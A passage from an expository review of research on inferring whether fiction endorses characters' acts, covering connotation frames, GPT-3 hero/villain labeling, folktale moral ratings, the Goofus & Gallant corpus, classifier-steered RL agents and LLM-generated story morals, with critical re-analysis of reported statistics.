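The frame for "frees" implies a positive view of Ana, but in the same sentence she "forges" a signature, a verb that probably implies a negative view of its subject. A program that averaged the two would rate her as roughly neutral, but a human reader sees that she forges the signature to free someone and weighs the verbs accordingly. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately studied verbs out of context and left the effect of context to later work.

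Crowd workers judged 1,000 common verbs, each used in five simple sentences, with three workers judging each sentence. Agreement was low, with an average alpha of 0.25, though workers seldom gave directly opposite answers. The researchers then trained a model to predict the frames of verbs it had not seen, and it got 68 percent of the entries right. On the development verbs, it got about 70 percent right, compared with 61 percent for always giving the most common answer. For the writer's view of the subject, the entry closest to endorsement, the figures were 62 and 50 percent. Only 8 percent of the verbs implied a negative view of the subject, so most disapproval of a character must come from something other than the verb.

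*Framing War Across Languages* (2026) applies these frames, and later extensions that record power and agency, to Wikipedia's accounts of wars. "Defeated" implies a powerful subject, and "survived" a vulnerable one. Any dataset about endorsement needs a separate column for power, since a tyrant can defeat everyone in a book without the writer approving of him.

### When a character's reputation gets into the score

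Language models represent each word as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. In models since about 2018, a word's embedding changes with the surrounding sentence. In *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis*, Field and Tsvetkov (2019) used human ratings of about 16,000 English words to train a program that predicts from a word's embedding how positive the word is. They then ran it on characters' names. In a plot summary of the Batman film *The Dark Knight*, the Joker got the lowest sentiment score, which fits his role as the villain.

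Some of that score may come from the Joker's reputation rather than the summary. When Field and Tsvetkov hid each word from BERT and gave it only the surrounding text, the correlation between predicted and human ratings of words fell from 0.83 to 0.70. The original predictions had therefore depended partly on BERT's existing associations with each word.

This matters most when a text reverses the usual roles. Field and Tsvetkov tested whether their method could tell which of two people or groups was portrayed as more powerful in news articles about a sexual harassment allegation against a comedian. Versions given the names were right 42 to 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. Hiding the names from BERT raised accuracy to between 50 and 59 percent. An earlier method that relied on verbs scored 71 percent on the 49 pairs it could handle, while no version of the new method scored above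 55 percent on those pairs. The test was about power, but warmth probably has the same problem, so a program trained on folktales with cruel wolves may score a kind wolf too low.

### Asking a model who the hero is

In *Heroes, Villains, and Victims, and GPT-3*, Stammbach, Antoniak and Ash (2022) gave a language model a text and asked it who the hero, the villain and the victim were. Their main test used 66 newspaper articles about fracking. For each article, earlier researchers had recorded by hand whether the public, the government, environmental groups or the oil and gas industry filled each role. The comparison method used word lists and the emotional tone of the text around each name.

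| Role | GPT-3 (% correct) | Word lists (% correct) | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Villain | 47 | 18 | 17 |
| Victim | 90 | 65 | 20 |
| All | 63 | 33 | 57 |

The word lists and GPT-3 both did best on victims, who were usually the public. For heroes and villains, the word lists did worse than picking one of the four groups at random, which would be right 25 percent of the time. GPT-3 did much better, though 57 labels are too few for a precise estimate.

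The scores leave out the model's most common mistake, which was naming someone for a role that no one filled. GPT-3 named a hero, a villain and a victim in every article, for a total of 198 answers, but the human coders had found only 57 such roles. Stammbach and colleagues scored only those 57. If they had counted every answer to an empty role as wrong, and no article had two labels for the same role, accuracy would have been about 18 percent. In presidential speeches, a smaller version of GPT-3 often gave all three roles to the same person or group. It also labeled a teacher a villain for a passage in which she comes in early because a student might someday cure a disease. Stammbach and colleagues suggest letting the model answer "not applicable", or first asking whether the text has a villain at all. A project should do one or the other, because many stories have no villain.

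Whether a character is a hero also depends on whose view is being described. When GPT-3 labeled the characters in a letter defending fracking, it named the letter's writer as the hero and the person questioning fracking as the villain. Those labels fairly reflect the writer's view, but they would be reversed for a letter from the other side.

Stammbach and colleagues also tried GPT-3 on plot summaries of eleven Disney films and judged all 33 of its answers defensible. For example, it named Cruella de Vil, Captain Hook and Scar as villains. But these films are so famous that the answers may have come from GPT-3's training data rather than the summaries.

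More recent projects tend to give each character a single moral score. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) sorts characters into four levels, from moral paragon to villain. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), GPT-4o rated 211 character profiles from 1 to 10, and the researchers labeled those at 5 or below immoral and the rest moral. Both projects study how well language models play moral and immoral characters. A rough sorting may be good enough for that, but it is too coarse to show which behavior a story endorses, because it doesn't rate particular acts.

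A single warmth score is especially misleading when the character changes. In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used language models to label how stories portray their protagonists, and one of their eight questions is whether the protagonist develops or stays the same. They didn't measure warmth, but it would be good to ask this question before scoring it. A character who develops needs a separate warmth score for each part of the story.

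### Warmth without adjectives

Even if the Ana story left out "kind and hard-working", most readers would probably still like her for taking a risk to help a neighbour. In *Show, Don't Tell*, Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether programs can detect this kind of portrayal. They had GPT and Claude models write 2,000 short stories in which each character had a set level of intellect, attractiveness and power. The models had to convey these levels through actions, without words such as "clever" or "powerful". Gemini, a model from a different company, then classified each level as low, neutral or high.

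Asking Gemini directly about the whole story worked best. Gemini was less accurate when it first listed words that described the character and then judged from the list, and even less accurate when it built the list one sentence at a time. COMET, an older program that can only handle simple events, did worst. Asking directly also held up better than the sentence-by-sentence methods as the number of characters grew, but its accuracy fell in longer stories.

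The researchers scored Gemini against the levels they had told the writing models to convey. They filtered out stories that failed their checks, but if any remaining story didn't follow its instructions, a correct reading by Gemini would count as an error. Jaipersaud and colleagues think their method could also measure a character's morality, though they didn't try it. The method was better at spotting high levels than low ones. Specifying that a character was a woman lowered accuracy on power by about 6 percent, while specifying a man did not. Before trusting a warmth score, a project should change the character's sex or background and see whether the score changes.

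Their rule for characters who change would also need replacing. It prioritizes how the character ends up, so someone who starts out foolish and becomes wise counts as highly intelligent. Applied to warmth, the rule would count a thief who reforms as a good character, and a program that inferred approval from warmth would then label the early thefts as endorsed.

### Measuring conduct and warmth separately

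Mitran and colleagues measured what folktale characters do separately from how warmly the tales portray them. Their questionnaire draws on *moral foundations theory*, which sorts moral concerns into authority, care, fairness, loyalty and purity. They describe it as having 16 items, and the published list has 15 questions about the character's actions plus a rating of how the story portrays the character, from 1 (villain) to 5 (hero).

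The portrayal rating is separate because a tale may celebrate a character who harms people, or make a helpful character look naive. In "Jack and the Beanstalk", Jack robs a giant and causes his death, so he would score high both for causing harm and as a hero. A single scale from good to bad could not record both facts.

Five trained annotators and five language models answered the questions for a sample of 50 stories. The table gives rank correlations for the annotators and for the two best models, GPT-4o and the much smaller open model Gemma2.

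| What the question was about | Example | Two people, on average | A sixth person against the five (estimate) | GPT-4o against the five | Gemma2 against the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Showing respect for authority | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Care | Causing harm to others | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Fairness | Cheating or lying | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Loyalty | Betraying someone | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
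| Purity | Exhibiting cruelty | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Portrayal | Villain to hero | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

On portrayal, GPT-4o's 0.83 seems to beat the human figure of 0.70 easily, but this is the uneven comparison that He and colleagues criticized, with the model scored against the average of five people and each person against only one other. To make a fairer comparison, suppose that pairs of raters correlate at *r*, and that a new rater of the same kind joins *k* others. The new rater's expected correlation with the average of the others is

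*r* × √*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* at 0.70 and *k* at 5, this comes to 0.80. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but it shows that GPT-4o did about as well on portrayal as another trained annotator would. The correction matters more for authority and purity, and GPT-4o was clearly worse than a person on both. On purity, a sixth person would be expected to score about 0.52, compared with GPT-4o's 0.36, although the uncorrected human figure is only 0.37.

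The result on portrayal is encouraging for measuring warmth, but the three other models scored much lower, with Mistral and Llama 3.1 both at 0.60 and the very small Llama 3.2 at 0.17. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Mitran and colleagues published their data, so a project can run its own model on the same stories.

They also report that GPT-4o's answer was within one point of at least one annotator's on 97 percent of the questions. That test is easy to pass, since on one question the five annotators' answers ranged from 1 to 5 and any answer would have passed.

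Both models also gave higher scores for moral relevance than people did. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o's scores were an average of 0.35 points too high, and Gemma2's were 0.94 points too high. Rank correlations can't reveal this kind of excess. Before using GPT-4o on the full collection, the researchers corrected its scores for each foundation by subtracting its average excess on that foundation.

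This corrects the average but does little to reduce a large error in a single rating. In the tale of the spoiled princess who banishes her parents, GPT-4o rated her actions 5 for betrayal, while the annotators' average was 2.2. Mitran and colleagues suggest that the model's rating mainly reflected the banishment, while some annotators focused on her later change of heart.

They then applied GPT-4o to all 2,697 folktales, from 55 countries. It rated 54.6 percent of the main characters as positively portrayed and 26.0 percent as neutral, which leaves 19.4 percent negative. An earlier study based on word lists had found that folktales teach mainly through good examples. After their correction, Mitran and colleagues found no consistent tendency toward good examples across all five foundations.

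These figures give reason to doubt the assumption that a story endorses its protagonist's conduct. Folktales should fit that assumption better than most fiction, yet GPT-4o judged that nearly half of their main characters were not portrayed positively. The exact share is uncertain because a model can rank characters well and still draw the line between "neutral" and "positive" in a different place from human readers.

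The rating of how warmly a character was portrayed had a correlation of 0.68 with good conduct and a weaker link, of 0.45, with bad conduct. The researchers take this to mean that good characters behave well and bad ones don't. But GPT-4o supplied both sets of ratings, so a favorable portrayal could have skewed its ratings of what the character did, and the real link may be weaker.

### Liking a character without approving of the act

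Research on audiences helps explain why warmth is an uneven guide to endorsement. In *disposition theory*, which the media psychologist Dolf Zillmann and colleagues developed from the 1970s on, viewers like characters who act in line with the viewers' own morals and dislike characters who don't. If viewers always approved of a character's behavior before they liked the character, their liking would be good evidence of their approval.

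Arthur Raney revised the theory in *Expanding disposition theory* (2004). According to *Seeing others suffer and enjoying it?*, a later review of this research, he proposed that viewers sometimes like a character before making any moral judgment, because they recognize a type of hero from other stories. They then interpret the character's actions to fit that first impression instead of examining each one. *Stories in Action* describes an experiment in which people judged characters' morality from their appearance before reading about anything the characters had done. The heroes were handsome and wore pale clothes, while the villains were ugly and wore dark ones. Liking a character for their appearance is not evidence that the story approves of something the character does, such as forgery.

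Liking someone affects how we judge their moral character, but information about what they did affects it more. Bocian, Myslinska Szarek and colleagues (2022), in *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments*, had 653 people make faces at a woman on a supposedly live video. In one condition she copied their expressions, which made them like her more, and in the other her face stayed still. Participants then read an assessment of her from work and rated her moral character from 1 to 7.

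| What the assessment said | She copied them | She did not |
|---|---|---|
| She always admits to being late | 5.77 | 5.18 |
| Nothing about her morals | 5.04 | 3.98 |
| She altered a job sheet to hide being late | 3.59 | 2.53 |

When participants had no moral information about her, liking her raised their rating of her character by about 1.1 points. Learning about the job sheet lowered the rating by about 1.5 points whether or not they liked her. So they kept some of their warmth toward her and still held the act against her. The participants thought she was a real person and rated her character, not the act, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about fiction.

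Thompson, Teasdale and colleagues (2023), in *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing*, showed people 25 minutes of a real police interview in which a murderer confesses. Some participants knew it was real, and others were told it was acted. Those who believed it was fiction identified with the murderer more, but their approval of his crime stayed low. The comparison is less reliable because the researchers excluded 37 people who suspected the "fiction" was real, and those people may have differed from the 42 who believed it was acted.

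Warmth is also a better guide to endorsement for some kinds of act than for others. In *Perceptions of Moral Violations and Personality Traits Among Heroes and Villains*, Eden, Oliver and colleagues (2015) asked 291 students to think of a hero and a villain from film or television and rate how far each broke moral norms, from 1 to 7. The students most often chose Batman as the hero and the Joker as the villain.

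| Norm | Heroes break it | Villains break it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 2.87 | 5.98 |
| Purity | 2.69 | 5.51 |
| Care | 2.06 | 6.22 |
| Fairness | 1.97 | 5.99 |
| Loyalty | 1.70 | 5.76 |

Heroes broke norms much less than villains did, so warmth is evidence about conduct. But the students thought that their heroes defied authority and offended decency more than they hurt, cheated or betrayed people. A character can show a fair amount of defiance and indecency and remain a hero, and an antihero can show more. Someone labeling endorsement needs to know whether the students approved of Batman's defiance or liked him in spite of it, and the ratings don't show which. The folktale annotators also agreed least on the authority and purity foundations. A program that relies on warmth is therefore weakest on rule-breaking, where human labels are also least reliable.

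### Checking each act

Mitran and colleagues suggest that future questionnaires tie each moral judgment to a specific action. For endorsement, this means asking about the character and the acts separately, and not letting the first answer settle the others:

1. Rate how warmly the story portrays the character, leaving out the act in question.
2. List the character's acts in neutral words.
3. For each act, look for evidence about that act in particular, such as a comment on it, the motive the story gives for it, or a consequence it caused.
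4. If there is no such evidence, write "not addressed", however likeable the character is.

Without the forgery, Ana is still "kind and hard-working", so the story portrays her warmly. The last column records the implied author's view.

| What Ana does | Label from warmth alone | Evidence about this act | Label after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works hard | Endorsed | The narrator lists it beside "kind", as a virtue | Endorsed |
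| Tries to free a neighbour jailed by mistake | Endorsed | He is innocent, and he comes home | Endorsed |
| Signs her employer's name without permission | Endorsed | It achieves the rescue, but the closing reproach counts against it | Left open |
| Apparently never tells her employer | Endorsed | None, unless the reproach covers this too | Not addressed |
| Sleeps soundly afterwards | Endorsed | "Better than she has a right to" | Condemned, mildly |

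Warmth gives the wrong label for three of the five acts. It gives the right label for the hard work and the rescue, which made her likeable in the first place. Her silence is the easiest to mislabel because the story gives so little evidence about it. In such cases, warmth can still give an annotator a reason to look again, or slightly more confidence in a label that rests on other evidence.

The check can fail if the person or program doing it lets the general impression influence the third step. A project can test for this by changing only how the story describes Ana. She might become "a sour and idle clerk" who signs the same name for the same neighbour, with the same result and the same reproach. The narrator's label for the forgery should stay the same, because the narrator's only relevant comment hasn't changed. If the label goes from "left open" to "condemned", the checker was judging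 Ana rather than the forgery. The implied author's label has slightly more room to change, since an author who chooses a sour heroine may be making a different point.

The reverse change keeps "kind and hard-working" but alters the act, so that Ana signs her employer's name to have an innocent neighbour jailed. A program that still outputs "endorsed" is relying on the adjectives. Most human readers would probably still think the act was wrong and decide that the narrator was being ironic when he called her kind.

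## Learning from stories that state their own verdict

Readers have to work out what the Ana story approves of, but some writers make their verdict clear. A fable may end with a moral, and a comic for young children may have one boy who always behaves well and another who always behaves badly. Researchers who collect such texts get their labels with almost no extra work, because nobody has to judge each act.

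Few stories state their own verdict. A program trained on those that do will later have to read stories whose verdict is much less plain, so its score on the training material matters less than its score on these other stories.

### Two boys and 1,387 sentences

*Goofus & Gallant* has appeared in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s. Goofus makes a mess, while Gallant cleans up and studies before he watches television. The writers want children to copy Gallant and not Goofus, so readers can tell from the boy's name alone whether the strip endorses what he does.

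The corpus that Al Nahian and colleagues released in 2025 contains 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017. Every sentence about Gallant is labeled "normative", meaning that the behavior fits what society expects, and every sentence about Goofus is labeled "non-normative". The researchers replaced both names with pronouns because a program could otherwise get a perfect score by looking for the word "Goofus".

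In 2019, Frazier and colleagues trained a version of BERT on the strip, and it classified 90.8 percent of unseen sentences correctly. The two labels are about equally common, so always guessing the same one would be right about half the time. In the 2025 release, BERT scored 94 percent. A program that only judged whether a sentence sounded positive or negative scored 62 percent, so BERT must have learned more than tone.

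The 94 percent figure needs checking. The same release reports a test using the 819 captions that come with pictures, in which BERT scored only 73 percent from the caption alone. Always giving the same answer would score about 59 percent. BERT trained on 655 sentences for that test and 832 for the other, but the extra 177 are unlikely to account for a gap of 21 points.

Repeated lessons could also inflate the scores. *Goofus and Gallant break the bad-good binary* (Jacobs, 2023) quotes a writer for *The Atlantic* who noticed that Goofus is greedy every December while Gallant enjoys giving. If one December strip is in the training set and another is in the test set, a model may only be recognizing a familiar lesson. Anyone reusing the corpus should put all the strips that teach the same lesson in the same set.

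Even here, a character's label doesn't always fit each act. One caption reads "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Breaking the camera was bad and admitting it was good, but the sentence gets a single label, and Al Nahian and colleagues report that their model struggles with such cases. The labels also reflect what one American magazine endorsed in a particular period. The *Atlantic* writer observes that the strips show adults' expectations of children changing over the decades.

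### From the comic to Plotto

Frazier and colleagues then tried the classifier on two other kinds of text without training it further. They reported an accuracy of 0.741 on plot points from *Plotto*, a handbook of stock plots, and accuracies of 0.65 and 0.731 on science fiction plot summaries.

An accuracy of 0.741 sounds respectable, but it depends on how common each label is. The paper's precision of 0.494 and recall of 0.535 are enough to work that out. Call the share of events that belong to the scored class *s*. The classifier makes two kinds of error:

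- It misses some events in the class: (1 − 0.535) × *s* = 0.465*s*.
- It wrongly flags others: 0.535 × *s* × (1 − 0.494) / 0.494 = 0.548*s*.

These must add up to the total error rate, which is 1 − 0.741 = 0.259. So 1.013*s* = 0.259, and *s* is about 0.256. This means about 26 percent of the events are in the scored class, so the classifier was no more accurate than a program that never flagged anything, which would be right about 74 percent of the time.

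The same figures let us rebuild the full table of results for the 555 events in the collection.

| | In the scored class | Not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flagged it | 76 | 78 |
| Classifier didn't flag it | 66 | 335 |

These counts give an MCC of 0.338, the value that Frazier and colleagues reported, so the reconstruction is probably right. The classifier had learned a modest amount, which its accuracy does not show. Its flags were correct 49 percent of the time, nearly twice the 26 percent that random flagging would achieve. With 555 events, chance would almost never produce a difference that large.

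The scored class is probably "normative". In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) trained the language model GPT-2 to imitate the plot handbook *Plotto*, and people judged 73 percent of the model's sentences to be non-normative. Because plots need trouble, this is consistent with about a quarter of the handbook's events being ordinary good behavior.

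Further training on examples from each new collection helped a good deal.

| Collection | Comic only (accuracy) | With further training, 2019 | With further training, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 0.741 | 0.838 | 0.897 |
| Science fiction summaries | 0.65 and 0.731 | About 0.85 | 0.875 |

The figures in the last column come from Peng and colleagues. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) misquotes the 2019 work, giving 83 and 85 percent as the scores without further training when they are the scores after further training. The difference matters to anyone hoping to avoid labeling their own stories, because the higher scores needed labels from the new collection.

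### Surprising is not the same as wrong

For *Plotto* and the science fiction summaries, people labeled whether the behavior in each event was surprising. These labels measure how typical the behavior is, not whether it is approved.

The classifier therefore learned from the comic to separate approved behavior from disapproved behavior, but was tested on separating unsurprising behavior from surprising behavior. If it correctly recognized a rare act of generosity as good, that could be scored as a mistake. The result shows that behavior a children's magazine approves of overlaps somewhat with behavior adults find unsurprising. The scores don't measure how well the classifier would detect approval in fiction, which could be better or worse than they suggest.

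Frazier and colleagues also dropped events that people disagreed about. They removed any *Plotto* event with more than one dissenting answer, leaving 555 of 900, and any science fiction event with even one, leaving 445 of 800. Removing unclear labels is reasonable when training a classifier, but in a test it removes the hard questions. If the classifier had been right on half of the 345 removed *Plotto* events, its accuracy on all 900 would have been about 0.65.

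Those missing events are also the ones most like Ana's forgery. Some people would be surprised that a kind clerk forges a signature, while others would expect it of someone whose neighbour is in jail.

### What a two-label classifier does to a story

Peng and colleagues found that the comic-trained classifier "did not transfer well" to ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life, even though going for a jog or taking a test is closer to the boys' world than a space war is. A likely reason is that most events in these stories have little to do with social norms. Every panel of the comic teaches a lesson, so the classifier was never trained on acts that nobody judges and had no "not addressed" label for them. The researchers had to collect new labels and train a separate model.

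They then used these classifiers to change what GPT-2 writes. GPT-2 received a sentence from a collection and wrote the next one, which the classifier labeled. If the label was "non-normative", the training step penalized GPT-2 for the sentence. Human judges later labeled samples of its output.

| Stories GPT-2 imitated | Non-normative before (%) | Non-normative after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | 58 | 23 |
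| *Plotto* | 73 | 53 |
| Science fiction summaries | 27 | 18 |

The first two rows are based on only about 50 sentences each, but the direction is the same in all three. The method works as a way to make a language model write less about bad behavior.

The method does not separate depicted behavior from endorsed behavior, because the classifier processes one sentence at a time. One of the sentences it labeled non-normative was about a man who thinks he is morally superior to his family because he is rich. A model trained this way learns to leave such a character out, even though a story against snobbery may depend on him. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier does not account for context, and they compare the method to teaching a model to censor itself.

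They also compared the classifier's verdicts with the emotional tone of 600 sentences, half from the science fiction summaries and half written by GPT-2. The verdict and the tone conflicted in 47 percent of the sentences. Because the verdicts came from the classifier and not from people, some of the conflicts may be its errors. Still, the result is consistent with the tone detector's score of 62 percent on the comic, and a project shouldn't use tone as a substitute for approval.

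### Giving an agent a comic-strip conscience

In the 2021 paper, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues used the classifier to steer *agents*, programs that learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. They call the classifier a *normative prior* because it biases an agent toward socially accepted behavior before the agent starts its task. Nobody has to demonstrate good behavior in the new setting.

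They built three small text games:

- In Playground World, a player gets ready for a team game. Helping or annoying teammates is optional and earns nothing.
- In Superhero World, a hero stops a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robbers is quicker than asking for information and persuading them to surrender.
- In Clerk World, a postal worker earns points by stamping forms. Each time the clerk helps a customer or colleague, one of the forms stops being worth any points.

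Fifty crowd workers described the available actions in ordinary English, so that the researchers' own choice of words wouldn't decide the result. The classifier gave each description a score *N* for "normative" and a score *U* for "non-normative". The researchers tried three ways of using these scores:

1. Multiply the game's reward for an action by *N*.
2. Multiply the game's reward by (*N* − *U*), so that a bad act can turn a reward into a loss.
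3. Leave the reward alone, and multiply the agent's own preference for each action by (*N* − *U*) before it chooses. This is *policy shaping*.

| Game | Agent trained on points alone | Agents that also used the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Skipped the optional acts | Methods 1 and 3 chose acts counted as normative about 40% of the time |
| Superhero | Preferred the short, violent route | Methods 1 and 2 nearly always took the peaceful route; method 3 did so more than half the time |
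| Clerk | Almost never helped | Methods 1 and 2 almost never helped; method 3 helped much more often, with about 40% of the top score |

In the first two games, every agent still learned to earn the full reward. Clerk World was harder because behaving well there meant giving up points. Methods 1 and 2 multiply the points an act earns to calculate its bonus, so an act that earns no points gets no bonus. Helping people earned no points, so the clerk had no reason to do it, however highly the classifier rated it.

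The classifier's average scores for individual actions make these results much less convincing as evidence that a conscience learned from a comic carries over to new situations.

| Action | *N* | *U* | *N* − *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | 0.127 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 | 0.122 |
| Share ideas | 0.360 | 0.253 | 0.107 |
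| Ask the informant | 0.333 | 0.294 | 0.039 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | 0.035 |
| Persuade the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | 0.015 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

On average, the classifier scored annoying one's teammates higher than sharing ideas with them, and shooting the robbers higher than talking them into surrender. Walking south got the lowest score of all. Asking the informant did score higher than beating the informant, which may be why the agents took the peaceful route. Playground World was supposed to be the easiest case, because a sports team is close to the subject matter of the strip.

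The 40 percent in Playground World is also hard to interpret, because the researchers counted an act as normative if it wasn't needed for the task and didn't make the player fail. Read literally, that definition counts annoying a teammate as normative.

The classifier's output also depended on how the actions were described. The researchers ran the Superhero test three times with method 2, describing the same actions differently each time. With two sets of descriptions, the agent strongly preferred the peaceful acts. With the third, it mixed peaceful and violent ones because the classifier had labeled some of them the wrong way round.

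Method 3 has another problem in its published form. The agent's preferences are raw scores that can fall below zero, and multiplying two negative scores gives a positive one. An action with a preference of −2 and a classifier verdict of −1.5 would end up with a score of +3, making the agent more likely to choose an action that both it and the classifier had scored negatively.

Later work by Mujtaba and colleagues avoids this by mixing probabilities, which are never negative:

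P(action) = (1 − α) × P(agent) + α × P(classifier)

The agent's choices depend only on the game at α = 0 and only on the classifier at α = 1. These classifiers also learned from better material, scenes from the MACHIAVELLI games that people had annotated for particular kinds of violation, such as killing or deception. They averaged 89 percent accuracy on games not used in training.

At α = 0.5, violations fell to 100, the level of random play, but the agents' share of the available points fell from 30 to 16 percent. The older method, training an agent with a penalty for harm, reduced violations in general almost as much, to 106, and lowered the share of points by only two percentage points.

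Mixing reduces a single kind of violation more than training with the penalty does, and it works on an agent that has already finished training. At α = 0.5, agents steered away from deception scored 79 for deception, compared with 98 for the agent trained with the penalty. A project can therefore choose which behavior to discourage, whereas the comic's single label doesn't distinguish lying from leaving a mess.

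### Naming the principle

The 2025 release of the comic addresses the coarseness of that label by adding a reason to the verdict. It attaches named principles, such as "be responsible" and "be compliant", to the 819 captions that have pictures. The crowd workers' first attempt produced labels too scattered to learn from, so the researchers turned to GPT-4o, in three steps:

1. One crowd worker described each picture in plain sentences without guessing at feelings, and another filled in anything missing.
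2. GPT-4o read the description and the caption, along with a note on whether the boy had followed or violated a norm. It named at least two principles from a list of 27. The researchers ran it five times on each caption and kept the commonest answers.
3. People checked a sample and marked which of the two principles fitted.

In a check of 100 captions, the reviewers agreed with at least one principle 93 percent of the time and with both 61 percent of the time. These figures aren't comparable to the crowd workers' kappa of 0.54, because the reviewers saw the model's suggestions before deciding, and accepting a reasonable suggestion is easier than arriving at it independently.

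A version of BERT then learned to predict the principles. It identified the main principle 53 percent of the time and one of the two principles 75 percent of the time. Its F-score for the main principle was only 19 percent, which suggests that it did well on a few common principles and badly on the rest.

BERT's input also included the note on whether the boy had followed or violated a norm. So it can suggest a reason for a verdict that somebody has already given, but it can't work out the verdict. In Ana's case, someone would have to decide whether the story presents the forgery as right or wrong before the program could suggest honesty or compassion as the reason.

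### Extracting a moral that nobody stated

Most stories don't include a model of good behavior like Gallant or end with a moral. In *Story Morals*, Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could supply a moral, which they define as a general lesson about the world that the narrator wants to give the audience.

GPT-4 answered a series of questions about each text. It summarized the story, identified the protagonist and antagonist, classified the protagonist as a hero, villain or victim, named the topic and rated how positive the story was. Then it gave the moral in one sentence and finally completed two templates, "___ is good behavior" and "___ is bad behavior".

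The templates are the most useful part for studying endorsement because they turn a lesson into a judgment about conduct. When the researchers applied the questions to 1,760 folktales from 54 cultural groups, the answers included "stealing" and "ignoring warnings" as bad behavior and "seeking forgiveness" as good. Grouping the tales by their full text mostly sorted them by characters, such as kings and daughters. But the templates require an answer for every story, including stories that don't present any behavior as bad.

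To validate the morals, the researchers used 144 texts, including folktales, summaries of books and films, personal stories from Reddit and political news. Students wrote their own morals for the same texts, and two students' morals for a text typically had no words in common. On a scale of up to 100 for similarity in meaning, two students' morals typically scored 25, a student's and GPT-4's scored 37, and two runs of GPT-4 scored 84.

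A program can agree with people more than they agree with one another, as GPT-4 did, just by giving middling answers. Suppose three people answer 1, 5 and 9. Their answers differ from one another by 5.3 on average, but a program that always answers 5 differs from them by only 2.7 on average. GPT-4 also tended to put two themes in one moral, which gave it more chances to match someone.

Three crowd workers then read each text with three morals, one from GPT-4 and two from students, and each chose the most applicable. At least two of the three workers chose GPT-4's moral for 68 percent of the texts. If they had chosen at random, this would have happened for 26 percent.

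Their agreement beyond chance was almost zero, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.01, but a kappa this low is compatible with a real preference for GPT-4's morals. Suppose every worker picks GPT-4's moral 62 percent of the time, whatever the text, and otherwise picks one of the students' morals at random. All three workers would then agree on about 25 percent of the texts and all choose differently on about 13 percent. The real figures were 27 and 14 percent. So the workers shared a general liking for GPT-4's morals, but the particular text seems to have made little difference to their choices, as we would expect if they were responding to style. Hobson and colleagues noticed that workers seemed to favor explicit morals with a cause and an effect, which GPT-4 often wrote.

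*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) also found that readers prefer machine-written morals. People in 14 language groups wrote morals for summaries of 14 novels, one from each group's part of the world. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to the human morals than the human morals were to each other. In a survey with more than 2,100 choices, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison.

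That survey included morals written for a different story, and readers strongly preferred the ones that belonged to the story they had read. How well a moral fits its story may matter much less when all the options are at least plausible, as they were for the crowd workers in 2024.

The models' morals were also more alike across languages than people's were. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. When GPT-4o sorted all the morals by ten basic human values, it found none of those values in 36 percent of the human morals and 3 percent of the models' morals. Gemini found a value in far more of the human morals than GPT-4o did, so the size of the gap depends on which model does the sorting, but both found a gap. In their own morals, the models favored common values such as security and benevolence and underused rarer ones such as power and pleasure.

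This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for unusual values in fiction. The moral produced for a novel that defends ambition or pleasure may be about kindness, and readers may well prefer it to an accurate one.

Piper (2025), in *Towards a perspectival moral history of the novel using LLMs*, applied the approach to more than 9,000 Wikipedia plot summaries of novels from the 20th and 21st centuries. The wording of a prompt affects the moral a model returns, so Piper assigned different prompts to the summaries at random to keep any one wording from skewing the results. Piper then looked for groups of moral keywords that tended to occur together. Random assignment can't correct for the choices the summaries' writers made about which events to mention and how to describe them. Trends found this way are evidence about how Wikipedia describes novels, and only indirectly about what the novels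 endorse.

### Why a moral doesn't settle each act

In "The Lost Camel", one of the folktales in the 2024 study, a man accuses four people of stealing his camel. They clear themselves by explaining what they observed. The king compensates the owner and makes the four his ministers. The morals that students drew from it were that good leadership brings good results, that a ruler must be just, and that intelligence will be rewarded.

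All three are reasonable. Annotators for *MORABLES* (2025), a test built on fables, could likewise choose more than one moral. But none of the three addresses whether the owner was right to accuse four strangers. The tale may imply an answer, which a reader would have to find in how it describes the accusation. A moral covers one theme, and most acts in a story have little to do with it.

Some story morals don't express approval of anything. One student's lesson from a news article about a budget dispute was that your own team can turn against you. This is a warning about how people behave, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the article endorses disloyalty. Hobson and colleagues state that a story moral needn't express a moral sentiment.

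When a moral does bear on an act, the act's label can depend on which moral the reader chose. A careful reader might give any of these three morals for the Ana story.

| Possible moral | The forgery | Her untroubled sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion sometimes means breaking a rule | Endorsed | Not addressed |
| A good result doesn't cancel a wrong | Condemned | Condemned |
| Kindness is rewarded | Endorsed only if the forgery counts as kindness | Not addressed |

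The last moral is probably the one a language model would give, because it is short, positive and about a popular value. It is also the least useful here, because applying it to the forgery requires answering the original question of whether forging a signature for a neighbour is an act of kindness or a crime that a kind person committed.

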